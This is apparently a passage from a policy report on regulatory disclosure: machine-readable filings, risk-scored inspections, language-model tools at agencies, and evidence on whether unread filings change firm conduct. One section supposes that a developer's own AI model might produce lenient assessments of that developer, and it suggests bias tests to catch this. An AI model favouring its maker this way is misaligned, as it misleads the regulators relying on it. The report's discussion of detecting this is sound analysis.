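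Chen, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Information processing costs and corporate tax avoidance*, studied what happened when XBRL made companies' accounts easier for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to analyse, although the IRS had not asked for the data. They focused particularly on small companies, whose accounts are relatively hard for outsiders to obtain and process. Tax avoidance fell significantly after adoption, but it fell less at companies that the IRS had already been monitoring closely. This difference supports their explanation that XBRL reduced avoidance by making monitoring easier, because that should matter least for companies already under close scrutiny.

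However, researchers cannot observe tax avoidance directly and have to infer it from figures such as the tax a company reports. Small companies were also the last to adopt XBRL, so no unlabelled group remained to compare them with. In an earlier account of the work for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the researchers said that XBRL also helps investors detect aggressive tax practices. The companies may therefore have been worried about their shareholders as well as the IRS.

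### Errors, private vocabularies and cost

The studies above assume that companies apply the labels correctly, but many did not at first. IAS Plus' *SEC Staff Provides Observations From Review of Interactive Data Financial Statements* (2010) reported that SEC staff used software to survey every labelled filing from June to August 2010 and published the most common problems. Thirteen years later, the SEC was still publishing sample comments on faulty labels. One concerned companies that gave their number of shares as a whole number in one place and in thousands in another, an error that leads a computer to calculate the company's size as a thousand times too large or too small. Software can catch many of these mistakes before filing, for example by rejecting a negative number where only a positive one makes sense.

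Extensions, the labels a company can create when no standard one fits, are a harder problem. If a retailer labels its stock "MerchandiseHeldForResale" instead of using the standard concept, the inventory search above will miss it, even though every figure in the retailer's report is accurate. *Information Processing Costs and Firms' Investment Efficiency* found that standard labels helped companies invest efficiently and that extensions hindered them. Banning extensions would not solve the problem, because a company with an unusual asset would have to use a label that means something else. The SEC's software can at least list a company's extensions so that staff can check whether it needed them.

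Requiring labels can also make reports longer. Blankespoor (2019), in *The Impact of Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice*, compared companies that had to label the details of their footnotes with similar companies that did not yet have to. Once the rule applied, companies put more numbers in their footnotes. The added numbers help anyone who searches the data with software, but they give an accountant who reads the whole report more to get through.

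The cost to companies is modest. In a 2018 survey of 1,032 smaller companies, those that paid an outside firm to do all the work spent a median of $2,500 a year, and costs for small companies had fallen by 45 percent since 2014. In a survey of 139 respondents, mostly larger companies listed on Nasdaq, the median was $7,500 for each quarterly report. Small companies still complained, and in February 2016 the House of Representatives passed a five-year exemption for those with less than $250 million in revenue, roughly 60 percent of public companies, but the bill did not become law.

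It is uncertain whether staff use the data enough to justify that cost. In the SEC's latest count, 43 of 55 types of filing under the main securities laws contain at least some labelled data. Staff have programs that highlight risky figures, compare companies and show how a footnote has changed since the previous year. The agency counts public downloads of its data, but it has not published how often its reviewers use these programs. In the survey for the 2025 audit of the review programme, some employees suggested that software could gather financial ratios, although labelled data had made this possible for every listed company more than a decade earlier.

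### Derivatives trades in dozens of formats

During the 2008 financial crisis, regulators did not know which banks owed what to whom through derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the chance that a borrower defaults. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required traders to report swaps, a large class of derivatives, to private databases called swap data repositories. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most swaps, began receiving the reports at the end of 2012.

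The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission had told traders what to report but not what format to use. In a March 2013 speech, Commissioner Scott O'Malia said the agency could not use the data in its current form because more than 70 dealers were each describing trades in the terms of their own internal systems. He said staff could not even find the "London Whale" in the files, referring to the enormous positions that had cost JPMorgan more than $6 billion in 2012.

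Even if each of these reports were complete and accurate, the regulator still could not add them up. A bank's total exposure is the sum of thousands of contracts with many counterparties, so the regulator learns very little from one report without combining it with the others. To do that, it has to know that "JPM Chase" in one file and "JPMorgan Chase Bank NA" in another are the same bank, and that two reports describe the same trade.

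Regulators around the world therefore agreed on shared codes, including a 20-character identifier for each company and another for each transaction. The CFTC rewrote its rules in 2020, and from December 2022 it required a standard set of fields with fixed formats. Repairing an omission in the original rules took about ten years, and dealers had to rebuild systems they had only recently built. The SEC, which oversees a smaller share of the market, will still accept PDF applications from businesses that want to run a repository until November 2029, although they are supposed to file them as labelled data.

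### Water pollution reports

Financial data are unusually easy to label, because accountants have spent more than a century agreeing on definitions. The EPA's water pollution reports are a useful test of machine-readable formats outside finance. Sewage plants and factories with permits to discharge into rivers must regularly measure what they release and send the results to their state or the EPA. For decades many sent them on paper, and officials either typed in the numbers or just filed the reports. A 2015 rule required most of these reports to be electronic from December 2016.

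Software can easily check a discharge report because the permit already contains the standard for judging it. If a plant may release a monthly average of 30 milligrams of suspended solids per litre and reports 38, software can flag the violation when the report arrives. It can also apply the EPA's test of severity, under which a plant is in significant noncompliance if it exceeds such a limit by 40 percent or more in two months out of six. Software can also detect a missing report, which a clerk working through paper files may overlook.

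By the EPA's count, the share of permitted facilities in significant noncompliance fell from about 20 percent in fiscal 2018 to about 9 percent in fiscal 2022. Electronic reports made it easier to identify these facilities, but the EPA and the states were also running an enforcement campaign against them, so the decline was not due to the format alone. Part of it came from pursuing missing reports, which improves the records but does not necessarily reduce pollution. Facilities also take their own samples, so a plant that samples only on its best days can submit a correctly labelled report that misrepresents its usual discharges.

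### The Financial Data Transparency Act

Companies that answer to several financial regulators often have to report similar information to each in a different form. The Financial Data Transparency Act of December 2022 required federal financial regulators to agree on common standards. According to GAO's *Regulatory Reporting Reform* (2026), the nine agencies involved run more than 500 information collections, though the law does not cover every collection.

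The law required the agencies first to issue a joint rule by 23 December 2024, setting standards for such things as company identifiers and dates. They proposed one in August 2024, missed the deadline, and published the final version on 25 June 2026. It took effect on 1 October 2026, according to FHFA's *Financial Data Transparency Act Joint Data Standards Final Rule* (2026), but it does not change what any company has to report. Most of the agencies must now write their own rules applying the standards to particular filings. These should take effect within two years of the joint rule, or by about the middle of 2028.

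KPMG's *Joint Data Standards Interagency Final Rule* notes that the agencies adopted the joint rule essentially as proposed. One of the few changes concerned an option for writing dates without hyphens. Such details matter because software that expects one format may reject or misread the other, and derivatives regulators ran into problems when nobody had settled them in advance. Still, the agencies needed three and a half years to agree on the easiest things to standardise. They may also have to replace old computer systems before they can combine the data, and GAO describes the savings for companies and regulators only as potential benefits.

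### What standardises well

A field works well if two people who know the same facts would fill it in the same way. Dates and identifiers usually meet this test. So do measurements with a fixed regulatory threshold, such as the solids in a plant's waste water, and counts, if everyone agrees what to count. A field for the type of fault would have made the reports of crumbling foam in Philips machines easier to count only if it had included an option for that fault.

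Categories such as the cause or severity of a fault are less reliable because filling them in requires judgement, as with GM's 24 codes. The regulator can improve these fields with clear definitions and examples, but it should expect some reports to be in the wrong category and keep the written descriptions so that staff can find those reports.

Reasoned arguments about risk are hard to standardise. A regulator can ask companies to tick a box if their product is safe, but every applicant would tick it, and the value of the claim depends on the evidence, the assumptions and what the company left out. The SEC requires companies to tag their written accounts of how they manage cybersecurity risk. Staff can then pull the same passage from thousands of annual reports and see which companies changed their wording, but they still have to judge whether each company's precautions are any good.

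Fixed headings are a sensible compromise for such arguments. In the common technical document for new drugs, each kind of evidence has a set place, but the company makes its case in prose and includes patient data that the FDA can use to test that case. A template for AI developers could similarly have strict fields for a model's name, an incident's date and a test score, and standard headings under which developers argue that the model is safe.

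## Risk scoring and AI tools for choosing what to read

Labelled data make filings easier to search, but an agency with few staff still has to choose which companies to examine. Many agencies use a simple rule, such as picking the companies with the most violations last year. Others have tried risk scores, statistical estimates of how likely each company is to have a problem. The best evidence on risk scores comes from inspections, because an inspector who visits a site finds out whether the prediction was right.

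### How a model ranks sites

For each past inspection, analysts record what the agency knew beforehand, such as the site's industry, location and earlier violations, and whether the site failed. Software looks for combinations of these facts that tended to precede a failure. One common method, the random forest, builds many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the site broke a rule in the last five years and whether it shipped more than five tons of waste. The site's score is the average of the trees' predictions. Officials can score every site, including those never inspected, and visit the highest-scoring sites first.

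An agency knows the outcome only at the sites its inspectors chose to visit. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) points out that medicine has long had a version of it, because doctors give definitive tests only to selected patients.

Suppose an agency oversees 1,000 small workshops and inspects only the 20 that neighbours complained about. Ten fail. If the data do not record the complaints, a model trained on those inspections will put the failure rate of small workshops at 50 percent. If only 5 percent of the other 980 break the rules, the true rate is about 6 percent, and inspectors could waste hundreds of visits. Testing the model on old inspections will not reveal the mistake, because they also leave out the workshops that drew no complaints. For types of site that inspectors have never visited, the model can only extrapolate,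 and the result may be wrong, according to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018).

Random inspections can fill the gap. The IRS audits about 15,000 randomly selected tax returns a year and bases its risk model on those audits rather than its ordinary ones, according to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022). Critics object that random audits burden honest taxpayers, and the IRS has come under pressure to shrink the sample. The SEC's required reviews under its three-year rule could serve the same purpose.

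### Water pollution

In 2018 Miyuki Hino, Elinor Benami and Nina Brooks, then graduate students at Stanford, tested risk scores on facilities regulated under the Clean Water Act. There are more than 300,000 such facilities, and the EPA and the states inspect fewer than 10 percent of them in a year, according to Stanford News' *Stanford students deploy machine learning to aid environmental monitoring* (2018). The researchers trained models on past inspections, scored every facility, and estimated how many violations inspectors would find if they followed the scores.

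With almost no limits on where they could go, inspectors were predicted to find seven times as many violations as they do now. The predicted number was still double the current one under realistic constraints, such as a minimum chance of inspection for every facility and a separate budget for each state.

These gains are predictions about inspections that never took place, so they will be too high if the model overestimates the risk at sites nobody has visited. The researchers also warned that companies could manipulate the data they report, or relax their standards if they knew their scores were low. They suggested inspecting some facilities at random and retraining the model from time to time.

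The choice of what to predict also affects which cases a regulator examines. *The Distributive Effects of Risk Prediction in Environmental Compliance* (Benami, Whitaker and colleagues, 2021) studied the EPA's campaign to halve the share of facilities in significant noncompliance. A model built for that goal predicts whether a facility will exceed the threshold for significant noncompliance, but not by how much. Among facilities with individual permits that exceeded the threshold for nitrogen, the half closest to it accounted for only 1.8 percent of the total excess, while a single facility accounted for 40 percent. Predicting the category shifted attention from the worst polluters to smaller facilities, in areas that were more rural and had fewer minority residents. Similarly, a securities regulator that scored annual reports by the chance of any error would probably find many trivial errors.

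### Workplace safety

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect less than 1 percent of the roughly 8 million American workplaces they oversee. From 1999 to 2014, OSHA ran a programme that allowed a much stronger test of targeting. Each year it listed about 3,500 workplaces that had the highest injury rates two years earlier, and about 7,000 with the next highest. If a local office could not inspect every workplace on its list, software chose some at random. The workplaces not chosen show what would have happened to the others without an inspection.

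Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied 16,141 entries on the lists from 2001 to 2010, of which the software had selected 6,977 for inspection. They found that an inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 percent reduction. They estimated the benefit at about $125,000, or 35 times the inspection's cost to OSHA.

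Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* is more cautious. Arnold Ventures funded the research, and its review relies on the analysis the researchers specified in advance. That analysis showed a fall of only 4 percent at inspected workplaces, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The analysis probably understates the effect because it did not adjust for the 24 percent of unselected workplaces that OSHA inspected within the next three years.

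The researchers then estimated how many injuries the same number of inspections would have prevented under other rules for choosing workplaces. One model predicted how many injuries each workplace would have. Another, called a causal forest, compared inspected and uninspected workplaces with similar features to estimate how many injuries an inspection would prevent at each workplace. They repeatedly split the sample in half, trained the models on one half and tested them on the other, so that no model was tested on its own training data.

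| Workplaces inspected | Injuries prevented, compared with OSHA's programme |
|---|---|
| Most injuries over the previous four years | 1.9 times |
| Most predicted injuries | 2.1 times |
| Largest estimated effect of an inspection | 2.2 times |

Three-quarters of the best rule's extra benefit (0.9 out of 1.2) came from a calculation that OSHA could do in a spreadsheet. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) explains that injury rates vary widely from year to year, so a single bad year is often weak evidence about a workplace. Some of the gain may also come from counting injuries instead of injuries per worker, because a visit to a large workplace can protect more people.

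OSHA never used these rules, so this gain is simulated too. It is more credible than the water-pollution estimate because it rests on the measured effects of random inspections. The models also worked about as well with only data that OSHA would have had at the time.

Employers might still have behaved differently under a new rule. Johnson and colleagues looked for such a reaction among workplaces close to the cutoff for OSHA's main list. Workplaces just above the cutoff were 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected, but those that were not inspected had no fewer injuries afterwards than workplaces just below it. The threat of inspection seems to have changed little, although OSHA did not tell workplaces that they were on the list.

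### From simulation to practice

The EPA has tested a risk score on real hazardous waste inspections. *Using Predictive Analytics to Improve Inspection Targeting* (Greenstone 2018) describes a random forest trained on inspections from 2000 to 2013. In a simulation using the 2014 records, the model's picks had about 50 percent more severe violations than the EPA's. A later summary, *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?*, puts the gain at 46 percent and adds that the data covered only about 2 percent of sites.

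EPA officials were unconvinced, according to the University of Chicago Energy & Environment Lab, which built the model. The lab and the agency therefore ran a national field test in which the model and the EPA each chose facilities to inspect. In preliminary results, inspectors found severe violations at 22 percent of the EPA's choices and 40 percent of the model's. The later summary gives a final improvement of 79 percent, which is larger than the simulated gain. The EPA then adopted the model nationwide. The test did not measure how much pollution the inspections prevented.

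A good prediction also has no effect if inspectors ignore it. When a city department gave its restaurant inspectors risk rankings, even a simple ranking by past violations predicted problems well. But the inspectors often overrode the rankings, and their decisions did not improve. J-PAL's *The Robot Made Me Do It* describes a proposed trial at the EPA that would study this problem by giving air-pollution inspectors access to risk predictions in stages.

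### Language models inside agencies

Risk scores work best with structured data. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can also read text, and agencies began using them on filings and reports in 2025 and 2026. According to a presentation by Gerig, the SEC receives more than 4,500 filings a day, and its staff use AI to summarise the public's letters about proposed rules. The SEC's compliance plan (2025) covers identifying high-impact uses of AI and ending those that break its rules. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, has said that AI should not be the sole basis for an enforcement action, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Outlines AI Vision in First Dedicated Address* (2026).

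CNN reported in July 2025 that, according to FDA employees, the agency's AI assistant, Elsa, had cited studies that did not exist, though staff found it useful for meeting notes. The European Central Bank's supervisors have one tool, Athena, for searching and comparing documents about banks, and another, Heimdall, for processing questionnaires about the fitness of bank managers.

OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* finds that most economic regulators are still at an early stage of using AI. One of its few measured results comes from Israel, where more than 23,000 nonprofits a year need a certificate of proper management. An AI system now checks their documents and flags suspicious cases for supervisors. The average response time has fallen from 45 days to one hour, but this does not show how many badly run nonprofits the system approves.

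### Whether standard formats still matter

A language model can find a company's inventories wherever they appear in a report, whatever the company calls them. It could also have grouped the differently worded reports of crumbling foam in Philips machines without anyone coding them first. If software can read ordinary prose this well, regulators could spare companies the cost of labelling. The length of filings would also matter less, and Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* reports the view that AI readers make the campaign against long filings increasingly irrelevant. An SEC official replied that the burden of long disclosures can still discourage companies from going public.

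One reason to keep formats is that even a small error rate produces many mistakes. The earlier search for companies with rising inventories and falling sales needs four figures from each of 7,400 annual reports, or 29,600 in all. A model that reads 99 percent of them correctly will get about 296 wrong. A misread figure often looks like a dramatic change, so many of the affected companies would be flagged as suspicious. Better models will make fewer mistakes, and one model can check another. But when a company labels its own figures, it states what each one means and is responsible if a label is wrong.

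A format can also make a company supply a fact it would otherwise leave out. No model could have extracted a lot number from the 225 infant formula reports that lacked one. The SEC seems to regard labels and models as complementary, since its staff are adding descriptions of what its data mean so that AI tools can use them. Language models, however, weaken the case for elaborate categories such as NHTSA's 24 fault codes, because staff can use them to sort the written descriptions again whenever they have a new question.

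### Errors and omissions in summaries

Omissions in a summary are harder for an official to catch than false statements. The official can check a statement against the original, but nothing in the summary points to a missing passage. The most important sentence in a long safety report may be a brief qualification that looks minor to a person or model without the right background.

Random spot checks are unlikely to catch a rare problem that the tool missed. In the earlier example of 10,000 reports, one real problem remained among the roughly 9,500 that nobody would open. An official who read 300 of those at random would have about a 3 percent chance of finding it. A better test is to mix in 100 old reports that turned out to matter and count how many the tool flags. Staff would have to disguise famous cases, because the model's training data may include accounts of them.

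Over time, officials who read only summaries may also build up less of the background knowledge that Cohen and Levinthal considered essential, and might become worse at noticing when a summary is wrong.

### Writing for machine readers

Companies adapt their reports when they expect software to read them. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang, Yang and Zhang used the SEC's download logs to estimate how much of each company's readership was automated. Companies with more machine readers made their reports easier for software to process. They also used fewer words listed as negative in a finance dictionary published in 2011. They did not similarly avoid words listed as negative only in an older, general dictionary, which suggests they were writing for programs that used the newer one.

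Replacing a few words is less likely to fool a modern language model. But a company can run its draft through the same kind of model the regulator uses and revise until the model's summary sounds harmless, even though every sentence in the filing might still be true. A regulator can make this harder by keeping its instructions to the model confidential, changing them from time to time, and having people read some filings in full.

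### Cheaper reports

AI also makes reports easier to write. Kingsley Napley's *Growing Risks for Regulators in the Age of AI* (2026) says that regulators are receiving more complaints, and longer ones full of irrelevant legal material. The law firm calls this evidence anecdotal and says formal figures for recent periods had not yet been published.

Official US counts do not show a general surge in reports so far. NHTSA received only slightly more vehicle complaints in the year to March 2026 than in 2019. Banks' suspicious activity reports rose by about 2 percent in fiscal 2025, a smaller increase than in 2023. These totals don't show whether the reports have become longer.

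A surge in reports could still come and cancel the benefit of faster reading. The office in the earlier example can process 100 reports a week and receives 90, with an average delay of half a day. If AI doubles its capacity to 200 but arrivals rise to 190, the average delay is still half a day. Cheaper reports would also encourage defensive reporting, as Takáts's model predicts.

Kingsley Napley suggests limiting the length of a first complaint and letting staff ask for more detail later. This suits complaints from the public better than technical safety reports, which may need more space for evidence.

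### Using a model made by a supervised company

An authority that oversees frontier developers may want to use the developers' own models to read their disclosures. A model could produce assessments that are too lenient toward its developer, by design or by accident. If the developer also used the model to draft the document, the document and the summary could both miss the same problems. The developer might also be able to see what officials were asking about, or cut off their access during a dispute.

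Regulators that avoided these models would lose access to some of the best ones, which are made by the companies they supervise. The OECD notes that regulators already struggle to match technology companies' expertise and may need to buy in skills. A sensible rule would be to check a model's assessment of its own developer against the output of a competitor's model or one that the authority runs on its own computers. Competitors have biases too, so officials should test for favouritism directly. They could give a model the same safety report twice, changing only the developer's name, and see whether the list of concerns gets shorter.

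## Whether disclosure disciplines firms when the regulator does not read it

Even with better software, regulators will leave many filings unopened. An unread filing may still change how a company behaves, for four reasons:

- Other people may read it. Investors, journalists, customers or neighbours may react to bad news, and managers may try to prevent that reaction.
- Managers have to look. Completing the filing means measuring something or writing a plan, and the company may find a problem that it wants to fix.
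- Lying becomes riskier. A false statement to the government can lead to a fine or prosecution, perhaps years later.
- The company cannot tell which filings officials will read, so it may behave as if they will read all of them.

A public filing can work in all four ways at once, which makes the effects hard to separate.

### Toxic releases and share prices

In 1986, Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, which requires American factories to report how much of each listed chemical they release or ship away as waste. The law set no limit on releases, but it made the figures public.

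The first Toxics Release Inventory figures came out in 1989. *Pollution as News* (1995) found that journalists were more likely to write about companies with high releases, and that the reporting companies lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day of publication. Konar and Cohen (1997) found in *Information As Regulation* that the companies whose share prices fell most went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

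Together the two studies suggest that investors punished polluters and that polluters responded. But a company with surprisingly high releases may simply have had an unusual year, or had more cheap ways to cut them. Investors may also have sold shares because they expected new regulation or lawsuits, in which case the market's reaction still depended on the government. The reaction also differed by industry. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* found that investors penalised chemical companies for increases without rewarding decreases, but rewarded electric utilities for decreases without penalising increases.

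The evidence on neighbours is mixed. Earlier research found that the inventory did not influence how households behaved, but Sanders found that people revised their beliefs about local pollution when the EPA added new data.

Reported releases have fallen since the reporting duty began in 1987, and many people credit disclosure, though factories were also subject to ordinary pollution rules over the same period, which could explain some of the fall. Bui's *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* tests whether disclosure deserves the credit. It uses data on individual oil refineries because the existing evidence came mainly from share prices.

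Some of the reported reduction may not be real. Factories can estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a new estimation method can lower the figure without any change in pollution. The reporting thresholds can also exaggerate reductions. A factory that uses a listed chemical, without making or processing it, generally has to report only if it uses more than 10,000 pounds a year. Suppose a factory uses 10,500 pounds and releases 2,000 of them. If it cuts its use to 9,900 pounds and releases the same share, it will release about 1,890 pounds but no longer have to report. The inventory's total then falls by 2,000 pounds, although actual releases have fallen by only about 110.

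According to *Disclosure as a Regulatory Instrument for the Environment*, a simple comparison of national totals can also understate the reduction, because the government has added industries and chemicals since 1987. Voluntary figures are probably less reliable than mandatory ones. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) cite research that found a strategic bias in companies' voluntary reports of greenhouse gas cuts, which may have been just greenwash.

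### Drinking-water reports

Most American water suppliers have no shareholders, and their customers cannot switch to a competitor. Even so, since the 1998 reporting year they have had to produce an annual report that tells customers about any violations of water standards. Suppliers with up to 500 customers only have to provide it on request. Larger ones must publish it, for example in a local newspaper. Those with at least 10,000 customers must mail it, and those with at least 100,000 must also post it online.

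*Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2023) used these size thresholds to study 46,900 suppliers from 1990 to 2001. It matched suppliers above each threshold with similar ones below it and compared how violations of health standards changed after the reports began. The duty to publish prevented about four violations a year for every 100 suppliers, a reduction of 33 percent, and the effect lasted through the end of the data. Bennear and Olmstead had earlier estimated that the duty to mail the reports reduced violations in Massachusetts by 30 to 44 percent. In the national data, mailing and online posting had no consistent extra effect.

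Baker and colleagues doubt that angry customers forced the improvement, because the effect did not vary consistently with customers' income, education, race or politics. They think operators probably learned from the reports and improved their processes. If so, the study is evidence that disclosure works by making managers examine their own operations.

A problem with this explanation is that suppliers already knew about their violations, because they had been reporting them to the authorities for many years. The smallest suppliers, which served as the comparison group for the publishing rule, also had to produce a report, so the main difference between the groups was publication. Managers may dislike seeing their failures in the local newspaper, whether or not their customers complain.

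The result is also less solid than it looks from the headline figure. When the researchers left out suppliers with more than 10,000 customers and used their preferred adjustment for size, they could no longer detect an effect. Suppliers can also avoid recording violations by choosing when and where to take samples, and earlier research had found that some did. The researchers could test for only one kind of evasion. Extra disinfectant kills more microbes but leaves more by-products that may cause cancer, so a supplier could avoid one violation by risking another. They found no sign of this. Under a 2024 EPA rule, states must send the agency the underlying monitoring data, which may make selective sampling easier to detect.

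### Mine safety records in financial reports

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires mine owners that file reports with the SEC to include their mines' safety records. The mine safety regulator already had these records, and they were already public, so the rule only repeated them in a document that investors were already reading.

Christensen, Floyd and colleagues compared mines whose owners file with the SEC to mines whose owners do not. After the disclosure rule took effect, safety citations and injuries each fell by about 11 percent at the SEC-registered owners' mines, relative to the others. *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, the legal scholar Woody's summary of one version of the research, gives 11 percent for citations per hour of inspection and 13 percent for injuries, based on 151 owners. Productivity also fell, so the extra safety seems to have cost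 the companies something, which makes it less likely that they improved only their paperwork.

Investors responded to the disclosures. An early version of the research, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, found that a company's value fell by an average of 0.39 percent when it disclosed an imminent danger order, which inspectors issue for the most urgent hazards. Christensen and colleagues conclude that the financial reports made investors more aware of safety problems.

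Investors may be only part of the explanation. Senior executives have to certify a company's annual report, so the rule also put the safety record in front of people who might never have looked it up and who could be liable for mistakes in it. Another possible cause is the explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in April 2010, which killed 29 miners. Its owner was a listed company, and other listed owners may have tightened their safety procedures in response. The comparison removes the effect of changes that affected every mine, but not of changes specific to listed companies.

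### Plans that managers have to write

Some laws require a company to study its own operations and write a plan, without specifying what the plan must achieve. Coglianese and Nash (2006) call such approaches management-based because they aim directly at how a firm manages itself. In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted such laws for toxic chemicals, requiring factories to review their production processes and set goals and procedures for reducing risk. In Massachusetts, the full plan stays at the factory and the state receives only a summary, so officials do not normally read most of what the managers write.

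Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared changes at just over 31,000 factories in states with and without these laws. Factories that had to plan made larger cuts in their toxic releases and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for example by changing a process to produce less waste. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* used differences in the timing and requirements of states' programmes, and also found effects on toxic releases.

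This is the best evidence that preparing a document can change conduct even if no official studies it. But both studies measure pollution with the Toxics Release Inventory, so they share its weaknesses. According to the second study, closer monitoring by regulators can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether the regulators can verify the figures. The factories' releases were also public, which gave managers a reason to carry out their plans that they would have lacked if everything had been confidential.

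The benefit of planning probably shrinks over time. In its first review, a firm finds the cheapest savings, such as fixing a leaking valve or dropping an unneeded solvent. By the third or fourth review, a busy manager may just change the date on the old plan.

### Liability and the hedge funds

A company can face punishment for lying in a filing long after submitting it. Suppose a false statement is worth $1 million to a company, and the penalty if the truth comes out is $20 million. Lying then loses money on average if the chance of exposure is above 5 percent. This holds even if nobody reads the statement this year, because an accident, a bankruptcy or a whistleblower may send investigators to the files later. Liability does much less to discourage vagueness, because a prosecutor could not disprove a statement like "we take safety seriously."

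Hedge funds provide an unusual test of disclosure without routine inspection. After the Dodd-Frank Act, most previously unregistered funds had to register with the SEC, follow compliance rules and accept inspections. A second group, mostly smaller funds, only had to file a public form, Form ADV, which covers matters such as auditors, conflicts of interest and past offences. The fund's adviser signs it under penalty of perjury.

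Honigsberg (2019), in *Hedge Fund Regulation and Fund Governance*, looked for two warning signs in the monthly returns that funds report to commercial databases. The first was suspiciously few small losses compared with small gains. Bernard Madoff, for example, reported only 16 losing months out of 215. The second was unusually high December returns, which can mean that a fund has been holding back gains. Each fund could have up to two warning signs in the 30 months before the rules changed and up to two more in the 30 months after.

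| Funds | Average warning signs before | Average warning signs after |
|---|---|---|
| Already registered | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Newly registered, with inspections | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Disclosure only | 0.46 | 0.12 |

Funds that only had to disclose improved about as much as funds that also faced inspections. Among the disclosure-only funds, 42 percent of those with an auditor switched to a new one, and 40 percent of those without an auditor hired one. A fund that had no audit had to say so on the form, though the form did not require it to get one.

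Investors could read the form too, so these results do not isolate the effect of fear of prosecution. Most investors probably already had access to much of the information, which suggests that their reaction was not the only cause. The SEC could still inspect a disclosure-only fund if it suspected fraud. The warning signs are statistical patterns that an honest fund can sometimes produce by chance.

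### Form PF, which only officials see

Form PF is closer to a filing with no outside readers. Registered advisers with more than $150 million in private funds file it, and it is exempt from freedom of information requests. When the form was introduced, about 200 large hedge funds with over 80 percent of the industry's assets had to report in detail every quarter, and smaller ones annually, according to *Change You Can Believe In?*.

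Officials do use some of the disclosures they receive. The SEC's *Annual Staff Report Relating to the Use of Form PF Data* describes how staff look for advisers whose reported returns or risks seem inconsistent with their funds' strategies. These checks have sometimes led to examinations and enforcement investigations. Advisers therefore have some reason to fill in the form accurately, but this is not evidence that the form changes how they manage their funds.

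Apparently no study isolates Form PF's effect on conduct, but Honigsberg's comparison offers a hint. Many of the inspected funds would have had to file Form PF by the end of the study, while the disclosure-only funds did not, yet the two groups improved by similar amounts. Any extra benefit from the confidential form, at least in the accuracy of reported returns, was too small to detect in a sample of this size.

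Fewer advisers may have to file Form PF in future. In 2026 the CFTC and SEC asked for comments on a proposal to shorten the form and raise its thresholds. The general threshold would rise from $150 million to $1 billion, and the threshold for large hedge fund advisers from $1.5 billion to $10 billion, according to the Investment Adviser Association's *IAA Supports Form PF Proposal to Raise Filing Thresholds*.

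### Misreporting where nobody checks

Large investment managers must also publish their shareholdings every quarter on Form 13F. A 2010 SEC audit found that staff mostly checked these filings only after someone else had pointed out a problem. *Do Hedge Funds Strategically Misreport Their Holdings?* (Cao, Da and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,550 hedge fund companies under this light supervision between 1999 and 2018.

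About 3 percent of the companies' filings were restatements, which are supposed to correct honest mistakes. The shares involved beat the market by about 9 percent a year after adjustment for risk, although they should have performed like any others if the mistakes were honest. The returns were highest between the original filing and the correction. Cao and colleagues infer that some funds deliberately misreported their holdings while they were still buying, to keep competitors from copying them, and corrected the record once secrecy no longer mattered. The researchers knew of only one penalty for breaking the 13F rules, a $100,000 fine for failing to file.

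The funds' behavior is a serious problem for the idea that liability alone disciplines firms. They knew their filings were public and that false ones were illegal, but the risk of punishment was tiny and secrecy was valuable.

The same research suggests that attention helps. Funds filed fewer restatements after the SEC refused more of their confidentiality requests, or after people downloaded their filings more often. The funds may have become more honest, but they may instead have stopped correcting their errors.

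### Letters to other companies

Companies also seem to respond when the SEC questions another company. *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure* (Brown, Tian and Tucker, 2018) measured year-to-year changes in the wording of companies' risk disclosures. Companies that had received no letter about these disclosures changed them more after the SEC had written to an industry leader or a close competitor. Bills et al. (2023) found that lessons from the SEC's letters also spread among companies in the same industry that use the same audit office.

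The SEC can therefore influence many reports by reading a few, which partly makes up for its selective reviews. But this depends on the SEC publishing its letters so that other companies can learn from them. The studies also measure changes in what companies write about their risks, and a company can describe a risk better without reducing it.

Companies seem to respond to scrutiny when they can observe it, as banks did when the Federal Reserve cut its remote monitoring. OSHA's unannounced inspection list had no visible effect on workplaces that were not visited.

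### The case against mandated disclosure

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made the best-known general attack on disclosure laws in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011). The paper mainly concerns documents, such as loan terms and medical consent forms, that are meant to help ordinary people make unfamiliar decisions. Most people do not read these documents, and many who try cannot understand or use them. A single document may be too long, and even short ones add up to more than anyone could read.

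They explain persuasively why legislators keep passing disclosure laws. Disclosure looks cheap, few people object to it, and it lets politicians respond to a scandal without banning anything. When it fails, legislators require more of it. Disclosure can also take the place of a rule that would have worked.

A disclosure law can work without a well-informed public. Water suppliers improved although most customers probably never studied the reports, and mine owners faced professional investors, who are better readers than the average borrower. But none of the water and mining studies compares disclosure with a direct rule, such as a stricter limit or more inspections. An 11 percent reduction in mining injuries is valuable, but it wouldn't justify abandoning a rule that could prevent half of them.

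### What remains when a filing is confidential

When only the regulator receives a filing, as with Form PF and some AI developers' reports, outside readers cannot put pressure on the firm. That pressure is the influence with the strongest evidence behind it. The main change for water suppliers was that their information was published, while mine owners' information was published more prominently than before.

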